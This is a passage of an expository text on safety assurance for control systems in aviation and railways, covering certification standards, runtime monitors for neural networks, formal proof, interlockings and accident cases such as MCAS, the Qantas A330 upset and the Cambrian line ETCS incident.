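DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software at any level, although 10⁻⁹ and Level A are in the same row. Level A means only that the developers have produced the prescribed evidence, so an engineer cannot enter 10⁻⁹ for a Level A program when calculating how often the aircraft's systems will fail. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, a maker that meets all the requirements can claim the target failure rate.

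Regulators themselves have questioned how much that evidence can support. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2006 position paper by certification experts from Europe and the Americas, who were concerned about relying on development assurance alone for a complex function that is critical throughout a flight. The experts suggested adding fault tolerance, such as diverse backup systems or simple designs.

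### What Level A requires

Developers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and record which requirement each part of the code serves. They base their tests on the requirements rather than on the code. At Level A, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. If the compiler adds instructions that match nothing in the source code, the developers must verify those too.

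They then measure how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that this measurement helps show that the software does what its requirements describe and nothing else.

Suppose a ground-avoidance program has one requirement, "pull up if the ground is close and the landing gear is up". A programmer has left in a switch used during development, so the code pulls up if

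(the ground is close OR the test switch is on) AND the gear is up

The testers know nothing about the switch, which stays off. They try three cases:

1. The ground is close and the gear is up, so the aircraft pulls up.
2. The ground is far away and the gear is up, so it does not.
3. The ground is close and the gear is down, so it does not.

Every case passes. Case 1 runs every statement, as Level C requires. Cases 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes of the decision, as Level B requires. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Cases 1 and 2 show this for the ground condition, and cases 1 and 3 show it for the gear condition, but no case shows it for the switch. The developers then have to explain the switch or remove it.

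This kind of coverage needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so a decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests. Trying every combination would take 1,024. But coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement. If nobody has specified what the program should do when its height sensor fails, tests can cover all the code without trying a failed sensor.

Structural coverage is also nearly useless for a neural network. Its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and its code mostly multiplies and adds them, so one ordinary input can exercise almost every statement. Cofer argues that nothing in such code can be traced to a design requirement, and that neither coverage nor formal methods could yet rule out unintended behaviour.

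### What proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use formal verification in place of some tests. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe how a subgroup of the committee revising the standard worked to make proof a recognised route to certification.

Developers who prove a function correct instead of running it have no test runs from which to measure coverage. *Testing or Formal Verification*, which draws on experience at Airbus and Dassault Aviation, discusses the objectives that DO-178C sets instead. Developers must show that the proof fully covers each requirement and that the set of requirements is complete. They must also look for unintended data flows and code that serves no purpose. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, they can meet these objectives by combining proof with human review.

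Proof does not replace every test. Developers still have to run the software on the aircraft's actual computer and justify their trust in the prover.

Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report that Airbus began bringing formal verification tools into avionics development in 2001, when the earlier standard DO-178B still applied. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes a critical application on the A380 for which proof replaced the traditional testing of individual units of code. Only the design phase and the checking of units changed, which made the method easier to introduce.

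Airbus also uses static analysis. In 2003, the analyser Astrée showed automatically that the A340's primary flight control software, about 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reports that Airbus was revising all its design and verification processes to take advantage of formal methods.

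Most of these accounts come from Airbus and its partners. They are good evidence that proof can satisfy regulators and is worth paying for on large products. But the accounts do not show whether proved avionics software has fewer faults in service than well-tested software, which already has few.

### Governors built into chips

A designer cannot avoid this work by putting the governor into a programmable logic chip. DO-254, the equivalent standard for airborne electronic hardware, uses the same five levels, and the FAA recognises it alongside DO-178C. If a chip is simple enough, engineers may test or analyse every combination of inputs. A complex chip needs controlled requirements, reviews and tests much like those for software. At Levels A and B, DO-254 calls for additional analysis, and formal methods are one way to do it.

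### Command and monitor pairs

Each flight control computer in an Airbus airliner has a command unit and a monitoring unit, which have separate processors and run different programs. Both calculate how far a control surface should move. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

Littlewood and Rushby describe this arrangement as turning a malfunction into a loss of function. The aircraft no longer receives a wrong command, but it needs another source of correct ones. An airliner can provide one because it already carries spare computers in case of physical failures. A small drone with one flight computer may have no backup that can take over.

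The threshold has to allow for harmless differences. Suppose a control surface moves at up to 40 degrees per second and the two units read their sensors a hundredth of a second apart. Two healthy units can then disagree by 0.4 degrees, so a threshold of 0.3 degrees would cause false interventions. If the monitor waits a tenth of a second to confirm a disagreement, a faulty command can move the surface by 4 degrees before the computer disconnects. Designers have to show that the aircraft can tolerate that movement.

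### Credit for a monitor

The operating channel and its monitor need not meet the same standard. Littlewood and Rushby cite a table in ARP4754, the industry guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, under which a Level C operating channel with a Level A monitor can serve a Level A function. The reasoning is that the aircraft is in danger only if the channel produces a bad command and the monitor misses it.

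Later editions replaced the table's fixed examples with general rules. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts, the manufacturer can develop one of them to Level A, or both to Level B, but neither may be below Level C. The manufacturer must show that the parts are independent, including in their requirements. Littlewood and Rushby's bound on missed interventions gives these rules a mathematical basis, although the rules contain no probability of imperfection.

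A Level C channel has to meet nine fewer objectives than a Level A one, with fewer independent checks and much less demanding test coverage. These reductions matter for a conventional program, but developers must still be able to trace a Level C channel's requirements to its code, which is hard to do for a neural network however good its monitor is. The car industry's ISO 26262 is more permissive here, because its split into D plus QM allows the supervised channel to remain an ordinary program.

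### The runtime-assurance standard

The standards body ASTM International published a more permissive design for unmanned aircraft in 2017 as standard F3269. Like Simplex, it combines a monitor, a switch and a fallback. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) explains that an AI component's output counts as untrusted even if the component's inputs are reliable, and that the manufacturer certifies the monitor separately as conventional software. Slagel and colleagues, who used a theorem prover to verify a general form of this design, note that NASA has also published guidelines for it.

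ASTM revised F3269 in 2021 and widened its scope from unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general. According to Cofer, the first edition was meant to win the FAA's agreement that a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle each time. This would be the aviation equivalent of retraining the cart's planner without rechecking its governor.

ASTM's approval of F3269 does not bind a regulator. For large aeroplanes, the FAA lists ARP4754, DO-178C and DO-254 as acceptable guidelines for development assurance, but not F3269. The FAA will consider other methods, so a manufacturer could still propose F3269 for a particular aircraft. It would have to persuade the FAA that the monitor makes up for the missing evidence about the AI component.

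Cofer's team tried the design on an aircraft that steers along a runway using a neural network and a camera. Three conventional monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline, using satellite navigation, simple image processing and motion sensors respectively. The governor could order the aircraft to slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on a runway that other aircraft may need.

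To provoke mistakes, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration shows that the design can handle a known weakness, but it does not provide a failure rate.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. On a runway they can, because satellite navigation provides a separate way to measure the aircraft's position. If the network had to recognise a person on the runway instead, the monitor might need a second network to check the first one's output.

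For the same task, He and Schumann's monitor can also switch between two neural networks before it resorts to the fallback. It switches based on earlier analysis of where each network performs better. The extra option keeps the aircraft working in more situations but makes the monitor's rules more complicated.

### How Auto GCAS decides

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the best-known governor in aviation, and the main controller it oversees is usually a human pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. When the predicted recovery would only just clear the ground, the system carries it out and then returns control to the pilot.

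A rough calculation shows how little time it has. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at 400 knots, or 206 metres per second, with its wings already level. If the pull-up bends its path with a net acceleration of 4g, the path is an arc with a radius of

206² ÷ (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,080 metres

The aircraft loses about 320 metres of height before it levels out. Each second of delay adds 146 metres to that loss, and so does each second spent rolling upright. An early recovery would leave more room for error, but fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive steeply, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

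The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. This ranking allows some missed interventions in order to keep false ones very rare. For example, the system should not act on unreliable terrain or position data, even if the aircraft is about to crash.

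Published tallies from the early 2020s credited Auto GCAS with saving about a dozen F-16s and slightly more pilots, since an F-16 can carry two people. In cases such as that of the unconscious student pilot whom Hobbs and colleagues describe, the aircraft would almost certainly have hit the ground without the system. The count is therefore strong evidence that the system prevents deaths, but it gives little information about how often the system fails to act. Military aircraft also do not have to meet the FAA's rules for airliners.

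### MCAS and the severity grade

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX also took control, with much worse results. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Each activation could move the tail up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had countered the movement.

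On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS and caused several other warnings that the crews had to deal with at the same time. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The argument failed because Boeing graded the severity of an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". It chose that grade partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The rules allow a major failure to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single fault. If Boeing had graded the activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded a design that relied on one sensor.

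The MCAS software did what its requirements specified, so better programming would not have helped, and a proof that it met them would have succeeded. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once for each high-angle event, and move the stabilizer no further than pilots could counteract by pulling on the control column.

A US law passed in 2020 led the FAA to emphasise documenting failure modes and pilots' response times more. Engineers now have to verify that a crew will recognise a warning and has a reasonable chance of acting in time, and consider what happens if the crew does not. The FAA still thinks it is not feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so this part of the argument depends on judgement, supported by simulator and flight tests where necessary.

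### Learmonth and the sensor filter

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising near Learmonth in Western Australia pitched down twice without any command from its pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, some of them after hitting the cabin ceiling.

The aircraft had three units that supplied angle-of-attack data, and one of them was producing brief, false spikes. The flight control computers had a filter that used the last good value for 1.2 seconds after detecting a spike. But if another spike arrived just as that time ran out, the filter could accept it as genuine. The computers then treated level flight as a dangerously steep angle of attack and pushed the nose down to protect the aircraft.

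Here the designers provided three sources of data, but a fault in one still reached the control surfaces. The argument failed at fault containment because the filter's specification did not cover spikes with that timing. Littlewood and Rushby blame a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes and point out that it had no diverse backup. They conclude that sensor data processing can be a single point of failure even when the rest of a system is diverse.

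Engineers could have found this error by proving that no sequence of false readings from one unit can produce a large nose-down command. A proof that the code matched the filter's specification would have missed it. Testing would probably have missed it too. Investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

MCAS and the A330's protection both acted on false angle-of-attack data, so both accidents began with a false intervention. A designer who wants credit for a governor has to assess the harm it could cause to a healthy aircraft as carefully as the harm it prevents.

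### Rules for learned components

DO-178C covers only traditional flight software, as He and Schumann note, so regulators need other rules for neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance in 2021, for systems that assist a human. Manufacturers have to define the range of inputs the network will face, check the training data and give measurable guarantees about performance on new data. They also have to decide whether this evidence about the learning process, together with explanations of the network's behaviour, is sufficient. If not, they have to add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation.

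A runtime monitor can provide that mitigation, so EASA's approach gives it some credit. The monitor makes up for evidence that the manufacturer cannot fully provide, but the network must still meet the other objectives. He and Schumann state that complete certification requires meeting all the objectives. This is less credit than F3269's designers hoped for, because retraining a network would still require new evidence about its data and performance.

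In 2024, EASA extended its guidance to systems that share tasks with people, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and plans but no equivalent list of requirements. It distinguishes networks that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, which are much harder to assess.

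A joint group from SAE International (the engineering society behind ARP4754) and EUROCAE has been writing a common process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard, still a draft in 2025, covers networks that finish learning before they fly.

At the start of 2026, neither regulator had a general rule allowing an unassured neural network to perform a function whose failure could be catastrophic, even if a Level A monitor supervised it. A manufacturer had to either give the network a task whose failure would do less harm, such as advising a pilot who can check the advice, or negotiate credit for the monitor with the regulator, aircraft by aircraft.

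## The assurance argument in railways

Railways have relied on governors since the nineteenth century, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to negotiate credit for one. According to railwaysignalling.eu, a website for signalling engineers, the principles of signalling come from the fact that a train cannot steer around another train and brakes poorly compared with a road vehicle. Signalling equipment therefore has to control the route ahead of a train and the train's speed.

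A signaller or a timetable program requests a route, and the interlocking rejects a request from either one if granting it could bring two trains into conflict. The signaller or timetable program is the main controller, and the interlocking is the governor.

### One route request

In 1962, Heald and Gore described an early electronic interlocking at Henley-on-Thames in England, where a single line led to three platforms. Even this small station had 34 routes. Suppose a train is waiting on the single line and the signaller requests a route into platform 2. The interlocking works through five steps:

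1. It looks for a conflicting route that is already locked, such as a departure from platform 1 onto the single line. If it finds one, it rejects the request.
2. It checks that no other train occupies the track on the route.
3. It moves the points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another, and waits for sensors to confirm that they are in position and bolted.
4. It locks the points and the route, so that no later request can move or use them.
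5. It changes the signal to green. After the train passes, the signal returns to red, and the interlocking keeps the route locked until the train has left it.

*Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) gives two basic conditions for letting a train enter a section of line. The line must be clear up to the limit of the train's permission, with the train ahead protected by that limit, and all opposing movements must be locked out. Both are safety properties, so the interlocking can enforce them by blocking requests.

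The checks depend on accurate track sensors. A common type passes a weak current through the rails and detects a train when its axles short-circuit the current. Pachl points out that dirt on the rails can make an occupied section appear empty. Automatic systems on open line therefore release a section only if it appears empty, the train has passed the signal at the far end, and that signal has returned to red, so the section stays locked if the sensors lose the train partway along.

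An interlocking also has to control every means of moving the points. In January 2008, a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, derailed a tram with a device he had made from a television remote control, injuring 12 people. According to Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, tram drivers there set the points from their cabs by infrared signal, and the boy had copied the signal.

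### From levers to voting computers

The first interlockings were mechanical. Signallers pulled levers connected to points and signals, and each lever moved steel bars that blocked the conflicting levers. On single lines, many railways also required a driver to have a token to enter the line. Pachl describes linked instruments at the two ends that release only one token at a time.

Relays later replaced the bars. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, explains that when a device operates, it opens the circuits of any device that would conflict with it. If a relay coil fails at a level crossing, the signals stay red and the barriers come down.

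Computers lack this natural bias towards the safe side, because a transistor can stick on as easily as off. A computer interlocking described in a European Patent Office record restores the bias with its output signals. A steady output means "safe", while permission for a movement requires an alternating output. A stuck transistor produces a steady output, so it cannot give permission.

British Rail developed the Solid State Interlocking to replace electromechanical equipment, and *Solid-state interlocking (SSI)* (Cribbens, 1987) reports that one was in operation at Leamington Spa. The system has three processors and acts on a result only if at least two agree. Other interlockings use two computers and stop if the two disagree.

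The third computer mainly keeps trains running. Suppose each computer breaks down once in 10,000 hours and technicians replace it within ten hours. A system of two stops whenever either breaks down, about every seven months. A system of three can continue with two, and stops only if a second computer breaks down during the repair, about once in 190 years. But a system of three also has three pairs of computers that could agree on a wrong answer, instead of one. Durmuş similarly points out that a majority vote accepts a wrong decision if two modules make it, even when the third is right.

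Designers also have to decide how much to shut down when the computers disagree. Durmuş compares setting every output to its safe value, which might turn every signal at a station red, with setting only the outputs on which the computers disagree.

### The coded processor

French engineers found a way to detect hardware faults with a single processor. They used it on the high-speed lines, on line A of the Paris regional network (in the SACEM system) and on line 14 of the Paris Metro. Every number in the program carries a check code, and the processor calculates the two separately. Schön compares this to "casting out nines", the method schoolchildren once used to check multiplication by comparing remainders.

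A simplified version uses a key of 97. The code for a number is its remainder after division by 97, plus a fixed signature that identifies the variable. Code arithmetic wraps around at 97, as a clock wraps around at 12.

Suppose a train is 500 metres from the point where it must stop, and it needs 180 metres to brake. The program subtracts to find the distance to spare.

- The distance, 500, leaves a remainder of 15. Its signature is 12, so its code is 27.
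- The braking distance, 180, leaves a remainder of 83. Its signature is 5, so its code is 88.
- The processor subtracts the values and gets 320. It subtracts the codes and gets −61, which wraps around to 36.

To check the result, a separate circuit divides 320 by 97 and subtracts the remainder, 29, from the code. This gives 7, which matches the expected signature, 12 − 5 = 7. The table shows what happens when something goes wrong.

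| Event | Value | Code | Signature found | Signature expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 320 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| One bit of the value flips | 448 | 36 | 73 | 7 |
| The processor fetches the train's length (150, signature 31) instead of the braking distance | 350 | 40 | 78 | 7 |
| The compiler turns the minus into a plus | 680 | 18 | 17 | 7 |
| The programmer typed a plus | 680 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

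In the middle three rows the signatures don't match, so the equipment goes to its safe state and the train stops. The code doesn't detect the error in the last row because a separate tool computes the expected signatures from the source code, so a plus in the source code gives the expected signature for a plus. The tool also makes compiler errors detectable, unless it makes a matching error.

Real codes also include a date that changes with every cycle of the program, so an outdated value fails the check. With the key in the example, a random error goes undetected about once in 97 times. Real keys have 32 or 48 bits, which reduces this to about one in four billion or one in 280 trillion.

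The code cannot catch design errors, however long its key. For example, it would not detect that a braking distance measured on dry rails was being used on wet ones. It also does not protect against deliberate attack. Schön notes that a variable's signature stays the same from one cycle to the next, so an attacker could copy it into a false message. Messages sent by radio therefore also need cryptographic protection.

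Other manufacturers built similar single-processor systems. Rutherford's *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* describes one by the American company General Railway Signal, based on principles the company developed in 1975.

### The B method on line 14

French engineers used formal proof to catch programming errors in SACEM. They wrote a formal specification for the existing software and tried to prove that the software met it. They found about 20 design and coding errors, and the system entered service a year late, according to slides from a workshop of the Réseau d'Ingénierie de la Sureté de fonctionnement (2001), a French network of dependability engineers.

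Matra Transport, the supplier, used the B method from the start for line 14, which opened with driverless trains in October 1998. In B, engineers first write an abstract model with an invariant, such as "no two trains have permission to occupy the same section". They then add detail in steps until the model is close enough to a program to translate into code. Each step generates proof obligations, which are formulas that must be true for the step to be correct. For example, if the invariant holds before the software grants a permission, it must still hold afterwards.

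Patrick Behm and other Matra engineers published the results in 1999 in *Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project*. The safety-critical software took 115,000 lines of B, which they translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. The prover handled about 92 percent of the 27,800 proof obligations automatically, and people guided it through the remaining 2,250 or so. No faults appeared in the proved software during later tests or the first months of service.

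This is a developer's account of its own product, and it covers only a short period of operation. Finding no faults in tests of this much code is still unusual. But the result applies only to what B covers. According to the workshop slides, B covers sequential code that runs without interruption, but not timing or the basic software underneath.

A proof in B shows that the program follows its specification, and the coded processor detects errors that the compiler or the hardware introduces afterwards. Dollé (2006), who worked at Siemens, explains in *Vital Software* that the company used the two together. The seL4 team used another proof to cover compiler errors, while the French system checks the computation every time the program runs.

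Engineers have since used B on larger systems. The automatic pilot for the shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport has 150,000 lines of code, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023). *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes the use of B on New York's Canarsie line.

### Checking each station's layout

A proved program still needs a correct description of the track. Suppliers write the general software once and add data for each railway, such as which sections adjoin and where the points are. If the data omits a set of points, the software may grant two routes that cross there while still behaving as proved.

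This checking took a lot of work for the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Siemens had proved the control software in B, but the proof assumed about 300 properties of the actual track. The usual prover ran out of memory on about 80 of them, so engineers checked those by hand. In *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues used ProB, a tool that evaluates the properties directly on the data. It checked all the properties in about 17 minutes and found exactly the faults that people had taken about a month to find. Engineers have to repeat the check whenever the track changes, so ProB saves time on each repeat.

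Showing that an interlocking's data never permits a conflict is harder, because the checker has to account for how trains and points change over time. A station might have 40 sets of points and 100 track sections. Even if each of these has only two states, there are about 10⁴² combinations, too many for a model checker to visit one by one.

In *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design*, Morley (1996) modelled British Solid State Interlocking data, but his first model was too detailed to be of general use for verification. He then found a simpler argument, which involves checking that each rule in the data preserves an invariant, without listing every state the station could reach. In a prototype, a theorem prover carried out these checks automatically.

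Morley also examined how neighbouring interlockings work together when a route crosses the boundary between them. He found moderately serious design flaws in their communication, and proved that a simple change would remove them with almost no loss of performance. Checking either station's data alone would not have revealed these flaws.

### The railway safety case

European railways organise this evidence under three standards. EN 50126 covers safety management for the whole system, and EN 50129 covers the approval of signalling equipment. EN 50716, published in 2023, covers software and replaces both EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains.

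The argument starts from a hazard. For the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends permissions and speed limits to trains by radio, the main hazard is that a train exceeds its safe speed or distance. The technical rules set a tolerable hazard rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each train, split equally between onboard and trackside equipment. This rate corresponds to SIL 4 and allows one such event in 100 years if 1,000 trains each run for 5,000 hours a year.

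The figure applies to random failures. For software, as in aviation, the grade determines how engineers must develop and check the program. They turn the client's needs into requirements, a design and then code, checking each stage against the one before. They then test the finished code against the same stages in reverse order.

EN 50129 divides the safety case into three kinds:

| Safety case | What it has to show |
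|---|---|
| Generic product | A reusable product meets its safety target under stated conditions |
| Generic application | A combination of products meets the target for one type of railway |
| Specific application | One installation meets the target, both as designed and as built |

Conditions for safe use link these documents. A product's safety case might state that the product is safe only if somebody checks its data after a restart. The company that builds the product into a larger system must either meet that condition or pass it on. Any conditions still unmet reach the operator as working rules. An independent safety assessor reviews the argument before the railway accepts it.

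### Lost speed limits on the Cambrian line

In October 2017, trains in Wales ran without some of their speed limits because a condition of this kind did not hold. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes the incident. The line had used ETCS since 2011 and had no signals beside the track. A SIL 4 computer at the control centre sent each train its permission to move and its speed limits. The temporary limits were stored in a second system, GEST, which had been developed less strictly.

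Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the SIL 4 computer detected a conflict between two permissions and restarted itself. It was designed to do this for safety, and did so 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary limits from the computer's memory. GEST should have sent them again, but didn't because part of its program had failed, probably due to a corrupted database.

The signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before restarting the service. The part of the program that failed also updated the screen, so the screen still displayed the data from before the restart. It showed every limit in place, and the signallers let the trains run.

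Three trains passed the next morning without a report from their drivers. The fourth approached a level crossing at 80 kilometres per hour, where the limit was 30, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt. The limit was meant to give people time to cross. Someone at a crossing who can see 150 metres along the line has 18 seconds of warning if a train is travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, but less than 7 if it is travelling at 80.

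The equipment on the trains enforced the limits it received. The failure was in the link between GEST and the SIL 4 computer. GEST was designed to SIL 2, and the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to compensate for the lower level. The check could work only if the screen received its data independently of the upload. One program failure disabled both the upload and the check, which made it a common-cause failure.

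The safety documentation did not expose this weakness. The written requirements never stated that the two functions needed separate paths. The hazard log required the screen to match the SIL 4 computer's data, but the corresponding test did not check what happened when the software failed. GEST had no generic product safety case, and its justification relied on work for a French high-speed line that was still being designed. The French project later removed the weakness by moving the limits to permanent memory, but the Welsh system kept the old design.

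The independent assessor noticed that an assessment of GEST was missing and placed the issue in its most serious category. It closed the issue after receiving a French railway review that predated the change of memory. RAIB concludes that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the fault, and that the client, Network Rail, probably lacked the experience to examine the requirements closely enough.

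A proof of the SIL 4 computer's code would not have prevented the incident. An attempt to prove that the screen always matched that computer's memory would have failed and revealed the problem, but someone would first have had to recognise that safety depended on the match. After the incident, staff began checking the limits independently every day and after each restart. Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator under the same title as the investigators' report, recorded that the regulator had closed two more of the investigators' five recommendations.

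### Why railways suit governors

An interlocking's rules refer to a fixed list of track sections, points and signals, whereas the cart's governor has to deal with people who may walk anywhere. Railway operators also know which vehicles they run, including their length, top speed and braking performance. And a train can usually stop safely, because the section it occupies stays locked and the interlocking keeps other trains away.

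Stopping can still create risks. A train on fire in a tunnel may need to reach the next station. A fault that stops traffic can also leave people running the railway without the governor's full protection. For example, signallers and drivers used verbal and written instructions while technicians worked on the Cambrian system.

### Trains that look for obstacles

Interlockings detect trains, but not a fallen tree or a person on the track. On most lines, the driver watches for these. Line 14 can run without drivers because its track is closed off, with doors along the platform edges. A driverless train on an open line with level crossings needs some other way to detect obstacles. Developers use learned perception for this.

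The detector needs a long range, because a train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.7 m/s² takes about 550 metres to stop. Human drivers often see an obstacle too late, so a detector could be an improvement even if it were far less dependable than an interlocking. European rules on railway risk allow a developer to argue by comparison with an existing system, which here could be a train with a driver. To make that comparison, the developer needs to know how often drivers miss obstacles that they could have stopped for.

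Supporting a claim that the detector misses at most one obstacle in 1,000 requires about 4,600 failure-free trials, the same number as for any other protection that acts on demand. Real obstacles are too rare to provide that many trials, so testers have to stage or simulate most of them in the weather and light found on the line.

Using several detectors could support a stronger claim. In 2023, Mario Gleirscher, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska published a risk assessment of an obstacle detector for slow driverless freight trains. The detector combined three modules, each with two channels, and a voter. They found that the hazard rate could be acceptable in particular settings, but they assumed that the modules were independent. That assumption may not hold, because fog can blind several cameras at once and networks trained on similar pictures may all miss the same unusual object.

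If the detector can only apply the brakes, its mistakes cannot release a locked route or raise a speed limit, so the existing protection against collisions between trains stays intact. But if the train also uses learned perception to read signals or work out its position, a mistake can give the governor false information. For example, a network that reads a red signal as green could take the train into a section the interlocking had closed to it, unless separate equipment on the train enforced the stop.
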